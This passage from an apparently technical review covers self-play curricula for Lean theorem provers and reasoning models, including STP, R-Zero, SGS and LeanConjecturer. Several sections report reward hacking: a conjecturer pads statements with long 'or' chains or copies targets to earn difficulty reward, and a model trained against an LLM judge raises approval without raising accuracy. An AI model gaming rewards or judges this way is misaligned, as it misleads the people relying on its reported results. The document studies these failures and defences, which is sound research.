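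In Lean, one accepted proof in 32 attempts establishes a theorem as firmly as 32 would, so STP can target statements the prover can barely prove. R-Zero learns from the majority answer, so it would miss a correct answer that appears in only one of ten responses. It has to target intermediate rates of agreement because at lower rates there is no clear majority.

A question with no correct answer can also earn full reward. For example, the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle can be 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on what "random" means. If five of the ten responses are 1/2 and the rest are split between the other two values, p̂ is exactly one half and the question counts as ideal. A formal statement would have to specify how the chord is chosen before anyone could prove it.

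As the questions got harder, the official answers became less reliable. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a stronger model, answer samples of the questions, and the share of official answers that matched GPT-4o's fell from 79% after the first round to 69% and then 63%. The largest model they tested in longer runs, a four-billion-parameter model, peaked at an average of 49.1% on mathematics benchmarks after three rounds and dropped to 46.5% after the fourth, while smaller models peaked earlier.

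Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong answers alone explain why the models' performance declines. The smallest model started to decline when about 71% of its official answers were correct, as judged by another model, Gemini, while the largest kept improving until only about 49% were. They suggest that training only on self-generated data may also reduce diversity or amplify a model's existing biases. A proof checker would remove the wrong answers but wouldn't necessarily prevent either of these other problems.

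### Noise in the pass rate

All of these rules use a pass rate estimated from a small number of attempts. For example, a statement with a true pass rate of 1% gets an accepted proof in only about 27.5% of batches of 32 attempts. In the other batches, STP can't distinguish it from a false statement. When a batch includes an accepted proof, the estimate is at least 1/32, or about 3%, which is three times the true rate.

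The table gives the chance that a statement lands in STP's window (above 0 and at most 1/4) with 32 attempts and with 8, assuming that attempts succeed or fail independently.

| True pass rate | In the window, 32 attempts | In the window, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false or out of reach) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 1% |
| 1% | 27.5% | 8% |
| 5% | 81% | 33% |
| 12.5% | 97% | 59% |
| 25% | 59% | 58% |
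| 37.5% | 10% | 35% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 14% |

With 32 attempts, the window mostly selects statements with true pass rates between about 5% and 25%. With eight, it misses two thirds of the statements at 5% and admits a seventh of those at 50%, which are too easy. No false statement gets in, however few the attempts, because the checker never accepts a proof of one. In Lean, noise therefore affects which statements are selected but doesn't make any accepted proof wrong. R-Zero lacks this protection because a chance majority can produce a wrong official answer.

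Noise also changes which tasks the rule in *Absolute Zero* favours. Zhao and colleagues write that it pays most for tasks of moderate difficulty, although 1 − s is highest when only one attempt succeeds. But very hard tasks usually have no successes at all, and then they earn nothing. Averaged over many batches of k attempts, a task with true pass rate p earns its chance of at least one success minus p:

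1 − (1 − p)ᵏ − p

With eight attempts, the average reward peaks at 0.65, for tasks with a pass rate of about 26%. A task with a 1% pass rate earns an average of only 0.07. With 32 attempts, the peak moves down to a pass rate of about 11%, so running more attempts shifts the target towards harder tasks.

This weakens the case against 1 − s in the earlier example of five statements. At the measured rates, the long disjunction, proved once in eight attempts, scored higher than the useful lemma, proved three times. If 1/8 and 3/8 were the true rates, the lemma would earn 0.60 on average and the disjunction 0.53. The order reverses because the disjunction gets no accepted proof in about a third of batches, and so earns nothing in them. Noise can reduce the incentive to write obscure statements, but it does so by penalising every hard statement, including the good ones.

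### Why the target moves

A pass rate depends on both the statement and the prover. Suppose the prover proves a conjecture in 10% of its attempts, trains on the successful proofs, and then proves it in 40%. The conjecture has left STP's window for the conjecturer, but the prover still trains on its proofs. At 70%, the prover no longer trains on them either. The conjecturer now has to write something harder to satisfy the same rule. *Dr. Zero* (2026) relies on the same effect to train a model that answers questions by searching. It describes simple questions as receiving less and less reward as the answering model improves.

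Huang and colleagues measured this movement by testing the answerer from the end of the first round on the questions from each of the first three rounds, with GPT-4o's answers as the standard. Its accuracy fell from 59% to 53% and then 47%, so the questions were getting harder for a fixed model. The models that the questions were meant to challenge, which improved from round to round, scored 48%, 53% and 45%, so the writer had kept close to its target of one half.

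The difficulty target can also change faster than the model writing the problems can adapt. In *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, a 2026 Stanford course report, Allen and Stäblein describe failures in both directions. They used Countdown, an arithmetic game in which a player combines given numbers to make a specified result. For example, a player can make 44 from 26, 4 and 2 as (26 − 4) × 2. One copy of a small language model wrote the problems, another tried to solve them, and a brute-force search checked which had a solution.

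In one run, the writer earned a reward only for problems with solve rates between 5% and 75%, and its training allowed large changes at each step. Its problems became easier until the solver got nearly all of them right. Almost every problem then earned zero, so the rewards could not guide the writer back to problems with solve rates in that range.

A later run had a more gradual reward, highest at a solve rate of 40%, and smaller training steps. This time the problems were too hard, with an average solve rate of 17% on the steps that had any usable problems. A batching error also discarded all the writer's problems whenever fewer than eight were solvable, which happened on 71% of steps.

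After Allen and Stäblein fixed the error, solve rates rose to around the 40% target. But the best version from that run solved only 45.5% of test problems on a single attempt, compared with 54.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems. The comparison is weak evidence because this was a course project with a half-billion-parameter model, 50 test problems and one run per setting. The record of the two collapses is more useful because Allen and Stäblein logged the solve rates at each step and could trace what had gone wrong.

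### How much the target itself adds

A system with a difficulty target usually differs from its baseline in several ways. STP, for instance, outperformed expert iteration, but expert iteration doesn't use conjectures. To isolate the target's effect, developers would have to compare a conjecturer trained on the target with one that writes statements without that training. Dong and Ma don't report such a run, so their results are good evidence that training on conjectures helps, but only indirect evidence for the window of 0 to 1/4.

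Zhao and colleagues made this comparison for code. When they trained their model to solve tasks but only prompted it to write them, its average score fell from 46.8% to 45.4%. They concluded that training the task writer helps but may not be the most critical part of the system. *CompassPlay* repeated the comparison with a related model and found that the difficulty reward raised the coding score from 55.0% to 56.9%. On mathematics, the reward made no clear difference, with scores of 47.7% with it and 48.0% without it. The version without the reward was run only once.

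In R-Zero, training the question writer added 4.9 points to the mathematics average of a four-billion-parameter model and between 1.5 and 1.8 points for three others. Those gains also include the effect of the repetition penalty. In a separate test on the four-billion-parameter model, Huang and colleagues removed the filter that keeps questions with three to seven matching responses. The average fell from 49.1% to 47.4% in mathematics and from 31.2% to 26.7% in general reasoning. Part of that loss may be unrelated to difficulty, because the filter also removes ambiguous questions whose official answers are unreliable.

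The baselines also differ in whether the task writer changes during training. In *Absolute Zero*, one set of weights writes and solves tasks, so training the solver also changes the writer, even when writing isn't rewarded. In R-Zero, the untrained writer is a separate model that stays fixed. A difficulty target adds less if the writer is already improving with the solver, which may explain why most of the gains are small.

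## Artificially complex conjectures and a model that judges quality

A conjecturer can keep pass rates in the rewarded range by making its statements more awkward rather than deeper. Bailey and colleagues ran self-play in Lean for 200 rounds, about four times as many as STP. When they rewarded the conjecturer only for difficulty, it eventually wrote statements with long chains of "or". Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third role, the Guide, which grades each conjecture for quality.

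### How SGS works

All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an openly available prover with seven billion parameters. The aim is to solve as many as possible of 3,323 target problems, which are machine-translated statements that remained after filters for easy and false ones. Each round has five steps:

1. For each target that the prover has not yet solved, the conjecturer reads the target and writes one new statement. The prompt asks for a lemma or related theorem that is simpler than the target and would help to prove it, and it forbids copies with renamed variables.
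2. The prover makes eight attempts at each problem, and Lean checks them.
3. The Guide reads each conjecture next to its target and grades it.
4. The prover trains on accepted proofs, but only for problems with a pass rate of at most one half.
5. The conjecturer trains on a reward that combines the pass rate with the Guide's grade.

The Guide's weights stay fixed during the run. Bailey and colleagues fine-tuned the Guide beforehand on 2,048 sample reports from GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, so that it would reliably write its grades in a machine-readable format.

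The reward for a conjecture with pass rate s is a product:

R = R_solve × R_guide

R_solve = 1 − s if s > 0 and s is not in the top 30% of the batch, and 0 otherwise

The two factors penalize different faults. The Guide may give a false statement a high score, but Lean will never accept a proof of it, so R_solve is zero. A padded statement may have an ideal pass rate, in which case only the Guide can lower its reward.

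### The Guide's rubric

The Guide gives three grades. Relevance, r, runs from 0 for a conjecture that is trivial and unrelated, or a copy of the target, to 5 for one that would make the target much easier. Redundancy, d, is 1 if the conjecture has premises that it does not need and 0 otherwise. Complexity, c, describes the conclusion and runs from 0 to 4. A single plain claim gets 0, and a few related claims joined by "and" get 1. Closely related alternatives joined by "or" get 2. Unrelated alternatives get 3 or 4, depending on how many there are, and so do conclusions with deeply nested logic. The score is

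R_guide = 0 if c is 3 or 4

R_guide = r + (2 − c) + (1 − d) otherwise

The maximum is 5 + 2 + 1 = 8. An overly complex conclusion earns nothing, however relevant the Guide considers it.

The rule penalizes irrelevance much less. A tidy, nontrivial conjecture that is irrelevant to the target gets a relevance of 1 and still scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. If the prover proves it once in eight attempts, its reward is 4 × 7/8 = 3.5. A perfectly relevant lemma that the prover proves six times in eight gets only 8 × 1/4 = 2, even if the top-30% rule does not affect it. The reward therefore encourages relevance only weakly. The prompt shows the conjecturer its target, which probably does more to keep the conjectures on topic.

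Bailey and colleagues then rescale the rewards in each batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The best conjecture in a poor batch therefore gets the same reward as the best in a good one. Minimo's labels were also relative to the batch, and the hardest tenth of a trivial batch was still trivial. In SGS the Guide reduces this risk, because a bad conjecture could get the highest reward only if almost the entire batch were bad.

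### What the conjecturer wrote without the Guide

To see what the Guide contributes, Bailey and colleagues repeated the run with R_solve as the only reward. They still gave the conjecturer an unsolved target each time and prompted it for a simpler lemma.

After about four million generated outputs, the conjecturer began to produce many more statements that the prover could solve. Nearly all of them had disjunctions (alternatives joined by "or") as conclusions, compared with fewer than 10% of the target problems. The conclusions also grew to almost ten times the average length of those in the target problems.

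The conjecturer was supplying more provable statements of suitable difficulty and the prover had more proofs to train on, so the run was going well by the usual measures, but the extra proofs did not improve the prover's results on the targets. With the Guide in place, the conjecturer kept the length of its conclusions and the share of disjunctions close to those of the targets.

### Why a disjunction earns a high reward

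A toy model shows how this exploit can work. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from the experiment. Suppose a conjecture has eight alternatives:

C₁ ∨ C₂ ∨ … ∨ C₈

Of the eight alternatives, one is easy, such as the inequality 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, and the other seven can never hold. To prove the whole statement in Lean, the prover usually has to pick one alternative and prove it. If it picks at random and always proves the easy one when it picks it, its chance of success is 1/8. If exactly one of its eight attempts succeeds, the conjecture earns R_solve = 7/8, the highest value possible with eight attempts. The inequality alone would earn nothing, because the prover never fails on it.

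The conjecturer can set the pass rate to almost any value by adding false alternatives. The table gives the average reward over many batches, ignoring the top-30% rule.

| Alternatives, one of them easy | True pass rate | Chance of at least one proof | Average R_solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 99.6% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 25% | 90% | 0.65 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 66% | 0.53 |
| 16 | 6.25% | 40% | 0.34 |

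In this model, the conjecturer's reward is highest with four alternatives. The best number rises as the prover improves. If the prover learns to recognise half of the impossible alternatives immediately, the conjecturer can restore the old pass rate by roughly doubling the list. This may partly explain why the conclusions grew so long.

Disjunctions also make the conjecturer less likely to write something false. It can list several claims without determining which one holds, and the statement is true as long as one of them is. That would explain why the number of solvable conjectures rose when the Guide was absent, although Bailey and colleagues do not test this.

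The prover learns little from the resulting proofs, because each one only requires it to choose among alternatives and then give an argument it could already produce. Practice in choosing helps little on targets that seldom offer alternatives. The real conjectures were surely messier than the model, and some Lean tactics can search through alternatives by themselves, so pass rates may not follow the 1/8 rule closely.

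A program that counts "or" symbols would catch the simplest cases, but the conjecturer could evade it by writing "if not P, then Q", which is logically equivalent to "P or Q". A language model is more likely to recognise such padding in other forms, which is a reason to use one as the judge.

### The five statements with the Guide's factor

In the earlier example of five statements with eight attempts each, a reward of 1 − s ranked the long disjunction first. The table below adds the Guide's factor but omits the top-30% rule, which makes little sense for a batch of five. The grades are invented, like the rest of the example, but follow the rubric.

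| Statement | R_solve | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | R_guide | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tautology | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Restated library lemma | 1/8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.63 |
| Useful new lemma | 5/8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 4.38 |
| Long disjunction | 7/8 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False statement | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The useful lemma now ranks first. After rescaling, it gets 1, the library lemma gets 1/7, and the other three get 0.

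The outcome depends heavily on whether the Guide rates the disjunction's complexity above 2. If the conjecturer writes alternatives that all concern the target's subject, the Guide may treat them as closely related cases and rate the complexity at 2. With no redundant premises and a relevance of 5, the disjunction would then score 6 from the Guide and 5.25 overall, more than the useful lemma. Training the conjecturer to raise its reward could therefore favour such disjunctions.

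### Which parts of SGS matter

Bailey and colleagues compared SGS with versions that lacked one or more parts. They counted a target as solved once the prover found any accepted proof, and for several runs they fitted a curve to estimate the share of targets the method would eventually solve. The baseline in the table trains the same prover by the same rule on the targets alone.

| Version | Conjecturer sees an unsolved target | Conjecturer learns | Guide | Result on the targets |
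|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | yes | yes | yes | fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | yes | yes | no | fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen conjecturer | yes | no | no | below both, above the baseline |
| No target in the prompt | no | yes | no | no better than the baseline |

Showing the conjecturer a target makes the biggest difference. In the version without one, the prompt was to write a nontrivial, interesting and meaningful theorem from a random area of mathematics. The conjecturer wrote many statements that were difficult for the prover, but training on them brought no gain on the targets. This version also lacked the Guide, but so did the "No Guide" version, which clearly beat the baseline. So the missing target must account for most of the loss.

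The frozen conjecturer provides the comparison that Dong and Ma's experiments lacked. The "No Guide" version did better than the frozen one even though its conjecturer degenerated, so training the conjecturer on a difficulty reward helped. The frozen version failed because its conjectures always came from the same distribution. As the prover mastered them, fewer had pass rates low enough to be used for training, until almost none were left and the run became effectively the same as the baseline. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also used a fixed model to write variations when it trained on individual hard problems, so it would face the same shortage in a long enough run.

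Training the model that proposes tasks does not guarantee a steady supply of usable ones either. Late in Pu and colleagues' strictest Python run, fewer than 1% of the tasks the model proposed entered the training pool. Progress slowed as the solver relied on older tasks, and then stopped.

In SGS, as the prover got closer to solving a target, more of the conjectures written for that target became part of its training. Bailey and colleagues note that conjectures should behave this way if they are useful stepping stones. But easier targets would also tend to produce easier conjectures, so the pattern would probably appear even if the conjectures did not help.

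### When the prover loses its randomness

If the prover gave nearly the same answer on every attempt at a statement, it would either always succeed or always fail, and R_solve would be zero in both cases.

The standard measure of a model's randomness is entropy. If the model gives probability qᵢ to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the entropy of that choice is

H = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

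Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because it raises the probability of outputs that have already earned reward.

Bailey and colleagues saw the effect of this when they trained the prover with CISPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. The prover's entropy fell quickly, and its pass rates clustered at 0 and 1. Hardly any conjectures earned a reward, so the conjecturer stopped learning. The full SGS system had essentially the same ceiling as CISPO without conjectures.

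The arithmetic of eight attempts shows how fast the signal can disappear. A statement has a mixed result, with at least one success and one failure, with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

where p is its true pass rate. This is about 99% at p = 1/2, but only 8% at p = 0.99 or p = 0.01, and under 1% at p = 0.999 or p = 0.001.

The rule used in the main SGS run avoids the collapse. It increases the probability of accepted proofs and ignores every problem with a pass rate above one half. That cut-off probably helps by not reinforcing proofs the prover already finds most of the time. But it doesn't fully explain the result, because a prover trained with this rule on the targets alone also lost entropy, though more slowly. The entropy stayed stable when conjectures were added.

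New conjectures therefore seem to help preserve the prover's randomness, which in turn produces the varied pass rates from which the conjecturer learns. Bailey and colleagues suspect that this feedback matters for language-model self-play in general. They don't rule out CISPO and similar methods, but expect them to need an extra term that rewards entropy or keeps the prover close to its original weights.

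### SGS against other methods

Bailey and colleagues tested three ways of training a prover without conjectures, each at several learning rates, so SGS was compared with a fairly strong baseline. The rule with the one-half cut-off did best, expert iteration was a close second, and CISPO came last. SGS passed the best baseline's fitted ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own ceiling was 7% higher.

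The baseline failed to solve 1,346 of the targets in four million generations. SGS solved almost 10% of these in eight million. The comparison somewhat favors SGS, which had twice as many generations. The group also includes only problems that one baseline run failed to solve, and a second run would probably have solved a few of them. Still, SGS made steady progress on this group from the beginning, while the baseline's curve was flattening out.

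SGS also overtook STP on the same targets after about one million generations. Bailey and colleagues used STP's published code, but with a larger batch size than for SGS and a learning rate tuned on plain expert iteration. The two systems differ in many ways, so it is unclear from this result which difference mattered. For instance, STP builds its conjectures from statements the prover has already proved, and it uses a length filter instead of a model judge.

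After 6.3 million generations, roughly 1,900 per target, the seven-billion-parameter prover had solved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B solved with four attempts at each. The larger model is from the same family and almost a hundred times the size. But the small model had also trained on these problems, so the large model's score is best read as a yardstick, which is what Bailey and colleagues call it. The comparison does not show that the small model had become the better prover overall.

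### How much the Guide adds

The difference between 67.1% and 65.5% is 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 of the 3,323 targets. Both figures are extrapolations. Bailey and colleagues fitted the share of targets solved after C generations with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the share solved at the start of the fit, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches as C grows. C_mid is the number of generations at which the curve is halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls how steeply it rises. The fit excludes the first 100,000 generations, when progress was unusually fast.

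SGS had not reached its ceiling when the run ended. The baseline solved 1,977 targets, and SGS solved fewer than 135 of the others. Even if SGS solved every target that the baseline did, its total would be at most about 63.5%. The estimate of 67.1% is therefore at least 3.5 points above anything observed.

To test the fit, Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to 100 random halves of the data from the main run. They found a standard deviation of 1.1% in the ceilings and advise caution about differences smaller than that. The Guide's gain is larger, but it is a difference between two ceilings. If each has an independent error of 1.1 points, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as large as the gain itself. Dropping the last 30% of the data moved the ceiling for SGS by 1.6%. Neither test measures how much retraining the models from a new random seed would change the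 result.

The version with the Guide was also ahead at every point in training, which is some evidence for the Guide that does not depend on a fitted curve. But the count of solved targets can never fall, so an early lead tends to last, which weakens this evidence. The fits may also understate the benefit, because the conjecturer without the Guide was still working properly until it degenerated after about four million generations. A longer run might have shown a wider gap.

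The effect on the conjectures themselves is far clearer. Nearly all conclusions were disjunctions without the Guide, while with it the share stayed close to that of the targets. But the rubric specifically penalises chains of unrelated alternatives, which it describes in detail, and Bailey and colleagues adjusted it by hand after looking at the conjecturer's output. The experiment therefore shows that a model judge can suppress a fault its designers have already seen and described, but it provides much less evidence about whether the judge would notice a new one.

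### Attempts to build on the result

Bailey and colleagues have released their target problems and code, with a separate script for each experiment. The scripts run on a single machine with eight high-end Nvidia GPUs (H200s), so an outside group could repeat the comparisons, though it would be expensive.

*CompassPlay* comes closest to a replication. It adapts the SGS code to the same 3,323 targets and compares several rewards for the conjecturer, including difficulty alone and difficulty multiplied by the Guide's score. However, it shows the conjecturer targets that the prover has already solved, whereas SGS uses unsolved ones, and it runs each method only once. After 150 rounds, the prover had solved 2,010 targets with the difficulty reward alone and 2,031 with the paper's own reward, a difference of 0.6 percentage points. The conjecturer's reward again seems to make only a small difference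 to the final count. The run with the difficulty reward took 4,652 GPU-hours, which helps explain why few groups repeat such runs.

The same paper describes a new way to earn reward with a useless conjecture, which is to copy the target in the prompt. Its method scores a conjecture by how closely the direction in which training on its proof would change the prover matches that of training on the target's proof, so repeating the target is the surest way to score well. By round 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near-copies, and an audit of an earlier round found that 77.5% differed from their targets only in names and spacing. SGS is partly protected because its targets are unsolved, and a copy of a target that the prover cannot prove has a pass rate of zero and earns nothing.

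### Whether a conjecturer could learn to fool the Guide

The Guide is a language model, and the conjecturer trains against its scores for hundreds of rounds. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that training against a judge can raise its approval rate without improving accuracy when the judge has no correct answer to compare with. A language model with four billion parameters answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou restricted the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

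Freezing the judge did not help. On a sample of the problems, a fixed copy of the original model accepted 65% of the wrong answers produced before training and 89% of those produced afterwards. Larger judges and judges from other developers also accepted more wrong answers after training. Zhou then used a panel of three models from different families as the reward, and all three had to agree. Training with this reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%.

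When Zhou repeated the experiment with a different model, the judge's acceptance rate became inflated in only three of five runs and stayed about the same in the other two. SGS also has a safeguard that these experiments lack, because its Guide does not judge whether proofs are correct. A conjecturer that fools the Guide can therefore waste the prover's time but cannot teach it a false theorem. At worst, SGS would probably behave like the version without the Guide, which still beat the baseline.

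Zhou found an effective defence for problems with definite answers, which is to make the judge write down its own answer before assessing the one it is given. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was merely told to recompute the answer. The Guide's task has no single answer, but the Guide could perhaps outline a proof of the target before reading the conjecture, and then check whether the conjecture would fit. However, its outlines would often be wrong, because SGS chooses targets that the prover cannot solve and the Guide is a copy of the model the prover started from. In a related test on programming problems, Zhou found that answering first made the smallest judge easier to fool, because most of its own solutions were incorrect.

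Bailey and colleagues saw no sign that the conjecturer was exploiting the Guide. The Guide's scores held steady over 200 rounds while the number of solved targets kept rising. They expect a frozen Guide to fall short on the hardest problems, since what counts as a helpful lemma changes as the prover improves. They suggest training it on the prover's history, for example by giving high scores to conjectures that the prover solved shortly before it solved the target. This would base the Guide's scores on results, but it would also reward conjectures that came just before a success without contributing to it.

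Pu and colleagues call the Guide a soft signal, because it changes what the conjecturer learns to write but does not keep bad tasks out of training. They suggest combining it with a strict filter on the data. In their Python experiments, they let a set share of invalid tasks through such a filter. At 20%, accuracy on the main task was still 65%, close to the 67% with no leaks, but at 40% it fell to almost zero. If the same held for padded conjectures, a filter based on an imperfect judge could still be useful. The comparison is loose, however, because their invalid tasks had no reliable answer, whereas a padded Lean theorem is still true.

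Chen and Li propose to discourage artificial complexity without a judge. The conjecturer chooses a mix of a known theorem's neighbours in their network so that short random walks from the mix spread as widely as possible. This is meant to stop it from repeatedly producing versions of one idea. The proposal is theoretical and assumes that a program can efficiently list the neighbours of any theorem.

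## Filters for triviality, novelty and diversity

Before the prover attempts a statement, developers can run Lean's existing commands that search for short proofs, which filters out some bad statements without using a model to judge them. If one of these commands proves a statement, the prover probably has little to learn from it. But the commands check one statement at a time, so they can't detect when a batch of acceptable statements all cover the same topic. To detect this, developers need to compare the statements with each other or with a set of targets.

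### Testing conjectures with Lean's own commands

In *LeanConjecturer*, Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline around two such commands. They gave OpenAI's o3 a file from Mathlib and asked for as many similar but not identical theorems as possible, without proofs. A conventional program copied the surrounding declarations from the file, because models often refer to nonexistent libraries and lemmas when they write these declarations themselves.

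Each conjecture then went through three tests. First, Lean had to parse it. Next, the command `exact?` searched Mathlib and the conjectures accepted so far for a theorem that directly proved the new one. If it found one, the conjecture did not count as novel. Finally, `aesop`, a general-purpose tactic that combines simplification with a search through standard rules, tried to prove the conjecture. If it succeeded, the conjecture counted as trivial. The valid and novel conjectures served as the seed for another round, up to 15 rounds per file. The table shows the totals for 40 seed files.

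| Stage | Conjectures left | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by o3 | 12,289 | |
| Lean can parse it | 10,950 | 1,339 |
| `exact?` finds no match | 4,130 | 6,820 |
| `aesop` fails to prove it | 3,776 | 354 |

The novelty test, `exact?`, removed 62% of the valid conjectures, while the triviality test, `aesop`, removed only 9% of the remainder. The second figure is low partly because `exact?` ran first and had already removed the trivial statements that follow from a single library theorem.

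`aesop` is also a weak test of triviality. The inequality 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² from the first section has a one-line proof with `nlinarith`, but `aesop` has no comparable method for nonlinear arithmetic, so the inequality would probably count as non-trivial. Adding more tactics would catch more trivial statements, and running a few tactics still takes much less compute than sampling dozens of proofs from a language model.

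False conjectures normally pass both tests, because neither command can prove them. So 3,776 is an upper limit on the number of useful theorems, and Onda and colleagues point out that these conjectures may be false.

### What training on the conjectures achieved

Onda and colleagues trained on 192 conjectures from a single seed file about interiors and closures, two basic operations in topology, rather than on the 3,776 conjectures. To get more training data, they kept conjectures that `aesop` could prove, so the experiment does not test the triviality filter.

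Onda and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the model Bailey and colleagues also started from, using a reinforcement learning method that compares attempts at the same statement. They measured its performance with 128 attempts per statement. After ten passes through the data, they added 121 conjectures about a related kind of set and trained for 24 more passes.

| | Before training | After 34 passes |
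|---|---|---|
| Accepted proofs, 192 training conjectures | 2,285 of 24,576 | 5,307 of 24,576 |
| Training conjectures proved at least once | 47 | 50 |
| Accepted proofs, 14 held-out conjectures | 466 of 1,792 | 536 of 1,792 |
| Held-out conjectures proved at least once | 9 | 9 |

The number of accepted proofs more than doubled, but nearly all of the gain was on statements the prover could prove from the start. Among the conjectures it proved at least once, the average pass rate rose from 38% to 83%. It never proved the other 142, which may be false or too hard, so it could not learn from them.

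A difficulty target would have removed many of the 50 solved conjectures as their pass rates rose, and required new ones. Here the set was almost fixed, so training mostly turned occasional successes into reliable ones.

### Old lemmas that pass as new

`exact?` still finds a library lemma after its variables are renamed, because Lean ignores the names. Most of the near-copies that *CompassPlay* found in its self-play runs differed from their targets only in names and spacing, so the same check should catch them if the search includes the target problem. Dong and Ma used a similar check in their Isabelle run, discarding any conjecture that Isabelle could show to be equivalent to its seed.

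Padding is harder to detect. This is one of the theorems that Onda and colleagues list as generated and verified, with the names changed:

```lean
example {S T : Set X} (hS : PreOpen S) (hT : PreOpen T) :
    interior (S ∪ T) ⊆ interior (closure (S ∪ T))
```

The interior of a set is the largest open set inside it, and the closure is the smallest closed set that contains it. A set is preopen if it lies inside the interior of its closure. Every set lies inside its closure, so the interior of any set lies inside the interior of its closure. The theorem therefore needs neither hypothesis, although it looks like a fact about preopen sets, and the union is unnecessary too. `exact?` can miss such a statement because it looks for one theorem that finishes the proof, and this proof combines two.

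At least seven of the verified theorems on that list have hypotheses they don't need. Developers could reject any statement whose accepted proof doesn't use every hypothesis, but that rule would also remove the inequality from the first section, because its proof never uses x ≤ 1.

A new definition can also make an old lemma look new. Mathlib already contains the lemma that an open set lies inside the interior of its closure, and "Every open set is preopen" restates it under a new name. A search that matches the form of the goal may not unfold the definition of "preopen" and so may miss the lemma.

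The filter can also reject too much. The search treats conjectures from earlier rounds as theorems, though nobody has proved them. If one of them is general and false, `exact?` can still use it to prove its special cases, so the filter rejects them as known, including the true ones.

### A rediscovered theorem

*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* uses the same novelty test in its Conjecturing-Proving Loop, which starts with a small library of definitions. o3 proposes conjectures, `exact?` removes those that follow directly from Mathlib, the library or other pending conjectures, and o3 tries up to 16 times to prove each of the rest. The loop adds proved theorems to the library, which o3 reads before the next round, and does not update any model's weights.

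The library began with three kinds of set, including preopen sets, under the neutral names P1, P2 and P3 so that o3 could not simply recall what mathematicians had written about them. The researchers wanted to see whether the loop would find a particular published theorem about P2 sets, which topologists call α-open. A set is α-open if it lies inside the interior of the closure of its interior. The theorem states that the intersection of two α-open sets is α-open, which is the hardest step in showing that these sets form a topology.

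The loop found the theorem in 5 of 20 runs. A simpler loop, in which o3 wrote each statement together with its proof, never found it in 20 runs with the same token budget. The simpler loop produced more theorems, an average of 328 per run compared with 106, but their proofs tended to be shorter.

Part of the explanation is the selection effect described earlier. Suppose o3 writes a statement with probability s and proves it on a given try with probability r. The simpler loop produces that theorem in proportion to s × r, because the statement and its only proof attempt have to come out right together. With 16 separate tries, the proportion becomes

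s × (1 − (1 − r)¹⁶)

If o3 proposes an easy theorem (r = 90%) and a hard one (r = 5%) equally often, the simpler loop produces the easy one 18 times as often as the hard one. With 16 tries, the ratio falls to 1.8. The formula assumes that tries are independent, which is not quite true because o3 sees Lean's error messages.

The growing library also mattered, since neither loop found the theorem when given only the initial definitions as context. In another test, o3 re-proved 99% of the loop's theorems when given the library as it stood before each one, and 91% when given only the definitions. Even minor lemmas can therefore be useful as context for later proofs.

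The result provides little evidence about the novelty filter, because the simpler loop differed in other ways and relied on an instruction not to repeat theorems. It also depends on using a model about as strong as o3. The researchers decided against GPT-5 because it was already too good at these problems.

### When a batch crowds into one topic

A batch of conjectures can lack diversity even if each one is new, non-trivial and of the right difficulty. In early experiments with STP, Dong and Ma found that after several rounds most conjectures involved algebraic manipulation, even when the seeds included number theory. They attribute this partly to LeanWorkbook, which contains many inequalities.

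A reward that scores each conjecture separately cannot reliably keep the conjectures diverse. If inequalities score slightly higher on average than other topics, the conjecturer does best by writing only inequalities. STP therefore gives each selected conjecture a weight in the conjecturer's training that depends on the rest of the batch. It chooses the weights to make the batch resemble the unproved statements in the dataset, which are its targets.

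STP compares statements by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. It computes each embedding by averaging the current model's final internal activations over the statement. The penalty d(x, y) for matching conjecture x to target y is the negative cosine similarity of their embeddings, so it is lowest when the embeddings point in the same direction. Since the same model writes the proofs, Dong and Ma expect statements with similar proof techniques to have similar embeddings.

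The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest total cost of moving weight from one to the other. Each of the m targets has weight 1/m. Let μ(x, y) be the part of target y's weight that goes to conjecture x. STP minimizes

Σ μ(x, y) · d(x, y)

subject to two conditions: no μ(x, y) is negative, and for each target y the values μ(x, y) add up to 1/m. The new weight of a conjecture is whatever it receives, P(x) = Σ μ(x, y), summed over the targets.

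An ordinary Wasserstein problem also fixes how much weight each conjecture must receive, so a target's weight may not all go to its nearest conjecture. STP leaves those amounts unfixed. The sum then splits into a separate term for each target, and each term is smallest when the target's entire weight goes to the nearest conjecture. P(x) is therefore the share of targets for which x is the nearest conjecture.

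This invented example has three conjectures and four targets. Each entry is a cosine similarity, so each target's weight goes to the conjecture with the highest entry in that target's column.

| Conjecture | Target 1: inequality | Target 2: divisibility | Target 3: primes | Target 4: counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
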